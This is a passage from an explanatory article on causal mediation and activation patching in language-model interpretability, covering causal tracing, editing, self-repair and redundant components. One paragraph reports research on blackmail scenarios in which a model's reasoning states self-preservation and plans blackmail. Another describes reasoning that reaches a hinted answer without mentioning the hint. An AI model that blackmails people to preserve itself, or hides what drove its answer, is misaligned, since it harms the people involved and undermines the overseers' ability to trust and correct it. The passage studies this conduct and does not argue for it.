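- total effect: E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
- direct effect: E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
- indirect effect: E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The direct effect is the change in the outcome when the treatment is applied but the mediator is held at its untreated value. The indirect effect is the change when the treatment is not applied but the mediator is set to the value it would have under treatment. In the earlier example of a degree that raises a CV's score, the direct effect was 0.10 and the indirect effect through volunteering was 0.02, which add up to the total effect of 0.12.

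The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. Suppose the screener adds its 0.05 for volunteering only if the applicant has a degree. A degree still raises the chance of volunteering from 0.2 to 0.6, so the total effect is 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.13 and the direct effect is 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.11. The indirect effect is zero, because applicants without a degree gain nothing by volunteering. The missing 0.02 comes from the interaction between having a degree and volunteering, so a statement such as "15% of the effect goes through volunteering" has no single meaning.

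In studies of people, nobody can observe Y(0, M(1)), because that would require an applicant without a degree who has exactly the volunteering record they would have had with a degree. Analysts have to infer it using strong assumptions. With a network, a researcher can create the combination by running the untreated input and overwriting the mediator with its value from the treated run.

### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

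Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used this method to ask where a language model recalls facts. They call their version causal tracing. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", it needs three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researcher saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
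3. In the patched run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but restores one activation to its clean value.

The total effect of the intact name is the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect through the restored activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the patched run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

Across 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, the residual stream at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, feed-forward contributions had indirect effects of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Activations on the last token of the whole prompt also had large effects in the final layers, but Meng and colleagues consider this unsurprising. The model has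 nearly computed its answer by then, so patching those activations transfers the answer and reveals little about how the model reached it.

Researchers often report recovery, the indirect effect as a fraction of the total. In the task where the model must say whether Mary or John receives a gift, suppose the logit lead of the right name is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. Recovery is

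(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

The same runs give a different recovery when it is calculated from probabilities. If these two names were the only options, the right name would have probabilities of 0.95, 0.27 and 0.88 in the clean, corrupted and patched runs, and recovery would be about 0.9. Recovery can also exceed 1 or fall below 0, and it becomes unstable when the corruption has little effect on the output. If the corrupted lead were 2.8, a patch that raised it by only 0.2 would have a recovery of 1.

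The type of corruption affects which components look important. Noise hides everything about the Space Needle, including that it is a landmark. If the researcher replaced the Space Needle with the Colosseum, a component that only encodes whether the subject is a landmark would have the same value in both runs, and patching it would have no effect. As with ablation, the choice of replacement value is part of the estimand.

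The effect can be much more concentrated than in GPT-2 XL. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studied a small transformer with 32 attention heads, trained on algebra problems whose symbols changed meaning from one sequence to the next. The researchers took each head's output from sequences where the model could copy the answer from earlier in the text, and patched it into sequences where it could not. One head had an average indirect effect of 0.91 on the probability of the answer, and no other head exceeded 0.08.

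They then found that this head attended to the earlier answer and raised the logit of whatever token it attended to, even when they had planted a wrong answer there. This matters because the patch alone could not show whether the head copied the answer or calculated it.

### Restoring a behaviour and disrupting it

The researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, inserting a corrupted value into the clean run. This disrupts the behaviour instead of restoring it, and the two experiments can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

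Suppose the right name has a lead of 3 when components A and B both have their clean values, and −1 otherwise. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run leaves the lead at −1, so recovery is zero and A looks irrelevant. Disrupting A alone in the clean run lowers the lead from 3 to −1, so A looks essential. If either component were enough by itself, restoring A alone would raise the lead to 3, and disrupting A alone would leave it at 3. Restoring a component tests whether its clean value is enough when everything else is corrupted, and disrupting it tests whether that value is necessary when everything else is clean.

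For disruption, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use the fractional fall in the lead:

1 − (patched lead / clean lead).

If a patch lowers the lead from 3 to 2, the fall is 33%. The fall is 100% when the lead reaches zero, and more than 100% if the wrong name takes the lead. This scale differs from recovery, because going all the way from 3 to −1 is a fall of 133% rather than 100%.

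### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Patching can also test a hypothesis about the steps a network follows. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) propose writing the hypothesis as a small causal model, matching each of its variables to a location in the network, and making the same swap, called an interchange intervention, in both. If the network and the causal model respond identically to every swap, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network.

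A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first calculates S = x + y, holds S in a hidden unit, L, and then adds z.

1. Run the causal model on (1, 3, 5). S is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6). S is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Return to the first input, but set S to 9. The causal model now gives 9 + 5 = 14.
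4. Run the network on (1, 3, 5) with L set to the value it had on (4, 5, 6), and check whether the output is 14.

If L played no part, the network would still output 9. If L held the complete sum, the network would output 15. An output of 12 would fit both a unit that holds only x (4 + 3 + 5) and one that holds y + z (1 + 5 + 6), so the researcher needs to test many pairs of inputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. Suppose L really holds only x, and the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9. The prediction will still be right whenever both inputs have the same y, so the accuracy will be about 10%. If the researcher chose half the pairs to share a y and the rest at random, the accuracy would rise to about 55%, although the hypothesis would be just as wrong. A score is hard to interpret without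 knowing how the researcher chose the pairs and what a wrong hypothesis would have scored on them.

This test is stricter than checking the network's answers, since a network can add perfectly without calculating x + y. It is also stricter than probing, which shows only an association. Geiger and colleagues applied it to two models that judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The sentences contained complex combinations of words such as "every", "no" and "not". A model based on BERT got 88% right on a difficult test, and swaps showed that it partly followed a tree-shaped logical procedure that combines the meanings of phrases step by step. An older type of network got 46% right and showed no such structure.

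Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the approach into a general theory of interpretability in *Causal Abstraction* (2025). Mediation analysis is a special case in which the causal model has three variables in a chain: input, mediator and output. But there are so many possible matches between variables and activations that a researcher who searches through them may find a good one by chance. If the match can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network can fit almost any algorithm.

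### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues tested their patching results by trying to change facts at the place where patching suggested the model recalls them. Their editing method, ROME, makes a small change to one feed-forward matrix so that the subject's name leads to a new answer. When they edited a middle layer of GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer for 99.8% of 10,000 test facts. They took the success of such edits as evidence that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers store facts.

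In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) pointed out that this success doesn't show whether editing other layers would work just as well. They used causal tracing on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, then edited each fact at several different layers. If tracing located the facts, edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing found the largest effects.

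The tracing effect had almost no relationship with the success of an edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13).

A ceiling effect may account for some of this. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, which left more for tracing to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain came on an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, in which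 the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise in the subject's name.

Hase and colleagues accept that tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a normal run, but they think editing shows where a change to the parameters can override that fact. Since later layers build on earlier ones, an edit in one layer may override information that the model would have added in another. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact, so their hypothesis is consistent with successful edits throughout those layers but harder to reconcile with the successful edits outside them.

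Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with attention heads. They studied a version of an earlier experiment in which researchers used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 heads, then shifted those heads' outputs to make the model more truthful. The 16 heads looked special at first, because the same kind of shift worked much better on them than on random sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

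However, the method calculated each shift from the same activations it had used to choose the heads, so heads with poor probes also received poor edits. Wang and Veitch removed this advantage for the chosen heads by training the best possible edit for each set of heads. The random sets then often did as well as the chosen heads, and both did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. Wang and Veitch also edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. Five of these edits matched fine-tuning the whole model, though none of the five heads had a high probing accuracy.

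Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that a location encodes the behaviour. They tested only one model and one concept, and they chose heads by probing rather than by patching. But the reasoning applies more widely, because a trained edit can add a new signal that later layers respond to, regardless of what the component did before.

Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing in two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Across layers, tracing and editing results had a correlation of 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other. In both models, different methods of locating facts agreed with each other, so noisy tracing is unlikely to explain the low figure. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports more success for localisation, finding that targeting selected layers helped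 to make models that process images and text forget particular people without using examples of what the models should remember. The paper distinguishes a layer's involvement in recalling a fact from its usefulness as a place to edit, so the layers were chosen by combining tracing with tests that moved parameters between models.

A better test of localisation would use models in which the right answer is known, because otherwise researchers can only check one method against another, which is circular. *LACUNA* (2026) provides such a test by fixing which parameters will store certain information before the model is trained on it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats localisation as useful but only a starting point, since a component with a strong effect may still be a small part of the mechanism.

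### Patching a single direction

A whole layer or head may carry several kinds of information at once, so researchers often try to patch only one direction in its activation space. If v is a vector of length 1, patching from input A into input B along v gives

new activation = b + (v·a − v·b) × v,

where a and b are the original activations. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was. A popular method called distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find the direction whose patch best produces the expected change in output.

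Makelov and colleagues warn that such a search can find a direction the model does not normally use. They illustrate this with a network that copies its input x. Its hidden units (h₁, h₂, h₃) have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. In normal operation, h₁ varies with x but does not affect the output, h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, and only h₃ carries x to the output.

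If we now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is (1, 1, 0)/√2, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, although h₃ still has its old value. The patch used the variation in h₁, which has no effect on the output, to activate h₂, which is normally dormant.

Language models have many dimensions in which this can happen. In each feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small, 3,072 neurons feed into an output of 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that carries the order of the names in the Mary and John task. They searched the feed-forward block in layer 8, which earlier research had found unimportant for the task, and the residual stream after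 that layer, which does carry this information.

| What they patched | Fall in the right name's lead | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

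Patching the whole feed-forward block slightly helped the model, but patching one direction in it removed nearly half of the lead. Removing the part of that direction that cannot influence the block's output eliminated most of this effect. Removing the corresponding part in the residual stream made little difference.

A part can have a larger effect than the whole if the block contains two signals that normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but find it implausible that the model uses such a pair in every block where a search would succeed. They also show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of edit ROME makes. They suggest that dormant pathways therefore explain the editing dispute, since an edit could work in a layer that never stored the fact.

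Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that have no effect on later layers, so even a genuine representation will usually have a disconnected part, and a test that removes this part may reject the representation. They demonstrate this on h₃, which everyone agrees carries the signal in the copying network. Removing the disconnected part of h₃'s direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject h₃.

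The patching formula requires rescaling the remaining vector to a length of 1, which that calculation does not do. With rescaling, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. But the suspicious direction also gives 5 under the same test, so the test can't separate the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in such a simple case, since rotating the hidden layer's coordinates makes the suspicious direction play the role of h₃. They argue that such a rotation is much less natural in a real model, where it would mix the activations of separate components.

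Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the feed-forward block switched only 4.2% of answers, although the model gets 91.6% right. They regard this as a failure to find any structure, and report accuracies of about 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often perform the same function, so a component that removes half of the lead matters even if it rarely switches the answer alone. Both sides have a point. With accuracy this low, nobody should have claimed to have found the main mechanism, but the low accuracy does not explain why patching one direction had so much more effect than patching the whole block.

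Much of the disagreement is about what a successful patch shows. It shows that changing this direction can change the answer, but the claim that the model normally uses the direction to represent the order of the names needs other evidence. Wu and colleagues say that interchange interventions stay within the activations' natural variation by construction. This is true of swapping a whole activation, but swapping part of one can produce values outside that variation. In the copying network, for example, h₂ is 0 for every input, and the patch sets it to 2. A researcher can guard against this by patching the whole component as well.

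### Written reasoning as a mediator

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text is a potential mediator between the question and the answer, and researchers can read and edit it without access to the model's activations. But the model can also reach an answer through internal calculations that the text does not mention, so even a plausible chain of reasoning may not have produced the answer.

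Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the importance of each sentence by resampling. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten difficult maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each, which averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence, they let the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, and kept the second kind of run only if the model wrote something with a different meaning. The importance of sentence S is

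D_KL[p(answer | different sentence) ‖ p(answer | S)],

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of final answers. Suppose 80% of runs end in "19" and 20% in "20" when the sentence is present, compared with 30% and 70% when a different one replaces it. The importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.58 nats.

This design closely resembles a randomised trial, because all the runs share the same earlier text and only the sampler's random draws determine which sentence comes next. The result is a total effect, because it includes everything the model goes on to write as a consequence.

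One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The model first calculated 20, from five digits of four bits each, but in sentence 13 it switched to converting the number to decimal, which led to the correct answer. Resampling showed that accuracy rose sharply at this sentence. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer at once, did not detect the change because the model had not yet done the calculation.

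The two methods also differed in which kinds of sentence they rated as important. Forced answers gave more weight to sentences that perform calculations, while resampling gave more weight to sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step. Resampling a calculation may have little effect because the plan has already made it nearly inevitable. As a further check, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time to estimate its direct effect on later sentences. The results correlated with resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Some difference is expected because resampling measures total effects, but a correlation this low gives only modest support to either measure.

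Macar and colleagues extended the method to ideas that return after deletion. In the blackmail scenarios, a self-preservation statement usually disappeared for good after one to four resamplings, and its absence changed the distribution of outcomes by only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Keeping only the runs in which an idea never returns makes the method less like a randomised trial, because the deletion affects what the model writes later. In the runs where self-preservation never returned, the model may also have turned away from blackmail for other reasons. That would tend to exaggerate the effect, so the small figure for self-preservation is fairly convincing.

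They also transplanted reasoning from one prompt to another. A different model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For 40 questions where the hint worked, they took reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and pasted its opening sentences under the question without the hint. This creates Y(0, M(1)), the combination nobody can observe in people. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they pasted in more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint therefore seems to act partly through many small biases in the written text.

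The size of that indirect effect is less certain, because Macar and colleagues chose only reasoning that had ended in the hinted answer. Any argument for a wrong answer might lead the model to give that answer, even if the argument was generated without a hint. A useful control would be to transplant reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint.

A researcher can also plant an error in the model's reasoning and see whether the model follows it, instead of letting the model write an alternative. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. The school maths problems had received different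 kinds of error from the others, so Jia and Mu also planted numerical errors in some of the harder arithmetic. The rate of wrong answers there was 64.5%, which suggests that difficulty matters more than the type of error.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model followed the planted step, especially on tasks it often gets wrong anyway. Human annotators judged that the model had ignored the error in 40% of one group of cases from the hardest set. A placebo edit to the same step would show how many wrong answers come from the interruption alone. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that altering one step rarely matters when other steps contain the same information, so a low rate of wrong answers is also ambiguous.

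The planted error may also change how the model works. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI as it added three-digit numbers one step at a time. In a chain that should read "511 + 30 = 541", for example, they changed 511 to 611 and checked whether the model wrote 641. Over 256 problems and five kinds of step, the model's next number followed the change 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, the model gave the original answer about half the time. When it could continue freely after an altered step, its output explicitly identified and corrected the error in about two-thirds of runs.

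They suspected that the model relied on these numbers until something looked wrong. To test this, they recorded the attention weights from 20 unaltered problems and forced the model to use them while it read an altered problem.

| Attention weights at the second addition step | Model follows the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to respond to the alteration | 21.1% |
| Taken from unaltered problems | 73.3% |
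| Taken from other altered problems | 14.7% |

In the control, shown in the last row, forcing borrowed attention weights on the model did not by itself make it follow the altered number, so the increase to 73.3% must depend on the weights coming from undisturbed runs. Attention is a second mediator here. The 21.1% is the total effect of changing the number, including the model's response to the error, and the 73.3% is the effect with attention held at its normal pattern. The second figure is probably closer to how much the model relies on the unaltered number, although an altered number combined with undisturbed attention would never arise in ordinary use.

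## When several components can each produce the behaviour

If removing an attention head leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, the head may still play a part in that behaviour, because another head may be able to do the same work. Suppose a behaviour depends on two heads, A and B, and write 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not.

| Heads left working | Either head suffices | The behaviour needs both |
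|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

When either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, removing one changes nothing and removing both ends the behaviour. A researcher who removed only one head at a time would get the same results as if neither head were involved. When the behaviour needs both heads, removing either one ends it. As the earlier patching example showed, restoring one head in a corrupted run fully recovers the behaviour if either head suffices, and recovers none of it if both are needed.

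Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these arrangements OR gates and AND gates. They add the ADDER, in which each component contributes a separate amount. Most methods for finding circuits rely on disruption alone, so they tend to miss parts of OR gates. Suppose a search deletes components one at a time and restores any whose deletion disrupts the behaviour. If it starts with A, it will delete A and then keep B, which has become essential, so the resulting circuit will contain only B. If it starts with B, the circuit will contain only A. Either circuit reproduces the behaviour, so testing whether the circuit works won't reveal that half of the mechanism is missing.

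### Overdetermination and pre-emption

Philosophers have long discussed such cases using the example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment, and either would have broken the bottle, the breakage is overdetermined. On the simplest counterfactual account, a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, so neither throw counts as a cause. In a case of pre-emption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's reaches it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, yet she clearly broke it. As *What caused what?* (2017) points out, the two cases differ only in when Billy's rock arrives.

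Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that both cases create blind spots in research on neural networks. Overdetermination could arise when two neurons feed a third that is close to its maximum. Suppose the third neuron's activation is 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = −5 + 10n and n is the number of input neurons that are active. With both active, the activation is almost exactly 1. Removing one input neuron lowers it by 0.007, and removing both lowers it by 0.993.

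Mueller's example of pre-emption is a backup head, which contributes only when another head fails. Mueller expects single ablations to find the primary head but not its backup. However, if the backup fully compensated for the primary head's removal, single ablations would find neither.

In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component makes some measurable difference. Mueller still objects to treating the missed components as a small loss, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the results would systematically omit those kinds.

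A component's influence can also stop before it reaches the output. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller found a practical version of this problem in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model that continues numbered lists. A previously identified circuit contained a feature that promotes the next number but no features feeding into it, because the method had kept only features with an effect on the answer. Mueller repeated the search using that feature's activation as the outcome and found upstream features that detected individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing lists.

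### Causes that matter only under a contingency

In Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation, a cause must make a difference to the outcome, but that difference may appear only when certain other variables are held fixed. Halpern's modified definition, which *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies to neural networks, allows those variables to be held only at the values they actually had. A set of variables is then a cause if changing it under these conditions would have prevented the outcome, and no smaller subset meets the same test.

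In the pre-emption case, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Taking away Billy's throw does not save the bottle, whatever we hold fixed.

The definition is less intuitive when both rocks hit the bottle at the same time. If Billy's throw is held at its actual value, the bottle still breaks without Suzy's. The bottle survives only if both throws are changed, so the definition counts the pair as the cause and each throw as part of a cause. The original definition also allowed contingencies that had not happened, such as Billy not throwing, and so counted each throw as a cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes another approach, which defines a cause as a necessary member of some set that suffices for the outcome. That also makes each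 throw a cause. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) argues that the two main theories in the Halpern–Pearl tradition both violate a principle that a theory of causation should satisfy. Since the definitions disagree, a researcher who calls a head "a cause" should also report which combinations of heads they removed and what happened.

When a head has a backup, a researcher can run the Halpern–Pearl contingency as an experiment. The researcher records the backup's output in a normal run, holds it at that value, and then removes the primary head. If the behaviour now fails, the primary head was producing it.

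### The hydra effect and self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that compensation was common in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They expected the answer's logit to fall by at least the layer's direct contribution to it, since later layers that relied on the replaced layer might fail too, but for most layers it fell by less.

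Two changes accounted for the difference. Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so removing a direct contribution of 1 logit would lower the answer's logit by only about 0.3. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the direct contribution and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. The compensation appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of encouraging backups.

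Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define self-repair as

change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

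Part of the effect arises because the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division makes the other contributions slightly larger. If they grow by 2% and the answer's logit was 15, it gains 0.3, which would account for all the repair in the example. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although they treat the figure as a rough guide.

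They traced another part of the self-repair to a small number of neurons that counteract earlier components. Suppose a head adds 1 to the answer's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 and self-repair is 0.7. The ablation measures the head's total effect correctly, and it looks like an underestimate only if we take the direct effect to be the head's true importance.

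### Whether the network is repairing anything

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, extend this point to self-repair in general. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false version. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting that signal, they varied its strength, λ. At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal values, at λ = −1 they have their values from the paired statement, and at λ = 0 they are halfway between. The contribution of a later unit to the original verdict was close to a straight line:

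E(λ) = own + γλ.

Suppose own is 0 and γ is −2. The unit opposes the signal in the same proportion at every λ, so its contribution rises from −2 in a normal run to 0 when λ = 0. That rise of 2 can look like the unit compensating for the lost signal, but a true backup's contribution would stay constant until the signal fell below some level, and only then change.

Of the 81 later units Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. They had selected units that promote or suppress words related to truth, so the high share of opposing units may not be typical. They also tested GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task, and seven of the ten heads they could test fitted a line, all with negative slopes. If this is right, those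 heads differ from Billy's rock because they were already affecting the outcome before anyone removed anything.

The same scale shows a problem with zero ablation. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false version. For the true statement, setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −2, which reverses the signal rather than removing it. For the false one, it corresponds to λ = 2, which doubles the signal. A later unit's response to zeroing the neuron would therefore go in opposite directions for the two statements.

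In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) also found opposition in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, each layer's output partly cancelled that of the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, some layers instead added a vector pointing in its direction. GPT-2 has backup heads but lacks this cancellation, so the cancellation can't explain all self-repair.

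### Compensation in models of different sizes

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured compensation on the Mary and John task in six Pythia models. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name, keeping the amount of damage similar across models. They then repeated the experiment while forcing backup heads and copy-suppression heads to keep their normal outputs. Copy-suppression heads normally reduce the logit of the name the model is about to give. The table shows results for three of the six models, in logits.

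| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the right name's lead | Fall with backups held fixed | Fall with backup and suppression heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, ordinary ablation slightly increased the lead, so a researcher might conclude that the retrieval heads were useless. The last column, which comes close to the Halpern–Pearl test, shows that the same ablation lowers the lead by 0.73 when the compensating heads cannot respond. The lead can fall by more than the contribution removed because holding a head fixed also affects the components after it.

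Compensation was much weaker in the largest model. Copy-suppression heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits from the lead at 410 million parameters but only 0.2 at 12 billion, so there was less suppression to lose. When the retrieval heads' weights were rounded to 4 bits, as developers do to make models cheaper to run, the share of the damage that reached the output also rose with model size, from 55% to 91%. Gupta and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a large model will tolerate compression because a small one did. But the trend comes from one task, and the 70% recovery in the Chinchilla model shows that a model with billions of parameters can still compensate strongly.

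Components can look redundant when the behaviour changes only after their combined loss passes a threshold. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied image-and-text models on images that conflicted with what the models had learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together changed some of the answers, and in 85.5% of those cases ablating any one head alone did not. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%. But removing individual heads still lowered the answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. If the lead is 2 logits and each head contributes 0.3, removing one head never changes the answer and removing seven does, even though no head can replace another. Huang warns that neither a positive nor a null ablation result can be trusted on its own.

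Not every behaviour has a backup circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that four models used to process whether something is alive, then looked for a second one. The best replacements recovered almost none of the behaviour. This makes a compact backup unlikely, but the search could have missed a large, diffuse one.

### Testing components together

One remedy is to remove components in combination, but n components have 2^n subsets, or about 2 × 10^43 for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small. Testing only pairs takes 10,296 ablations, and testing only triples takes 487,344.

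*Conditional Co-Ablation* reduces the number of ablations needed by starting from known components. Three heads in GPT-2 Small write the right name in the Mary and John task. Removing them changes the right name's lead of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight known backups compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. To find such backups, the method measures how much more a candidate's removal matters once the three primary heads are gone. In the OR gate, B scores 1 because removing it has an effect of 0 while A is present and 1 once A is gone. Scoring the other 141 heads takes 284 ablation settings, including two shared reference runs.

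The scores identified the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the method was not just finding heads that matter in any damaged network. But if no single ablation has revealed any member of a redundant group, a researcher using the method doesn't know what to remove first.

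Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by testing each connection both ways, disrupting it in a clean run and restoring it in a corrupted one. Connections that matter only when disrupted belong to AND gates, those that matter only when restored belong to OR gates, and those that matter in both tests belong to ADDERs. In GPT-2 Small, OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, while AND gates joined heads with different functions. Circuits from the combined method also varied less between random seeds. But the labels depend on where the researcher sets the cut-offs. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, some ADDERs will look like AND or OR gates.

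Shapley values, which come from game theory, instead divide the credit among components. Restoring the components of a fully ablated network one at a time can change the behaviour at each step. A component's Shapley value is the change when it returns, averaged over all possible orders. When either head suffices, the first to return gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each has a value of one half. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) notes that the values always add up to the total effect and that any component that never contributes gets zero.

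When the behaviour needs both heads, the one that returns last gets the credit, so each again has a value of one half. Shapley values therefore cannot distinguish the two cases in the truth table. The interaction between the heads can:

v(A and B) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither),

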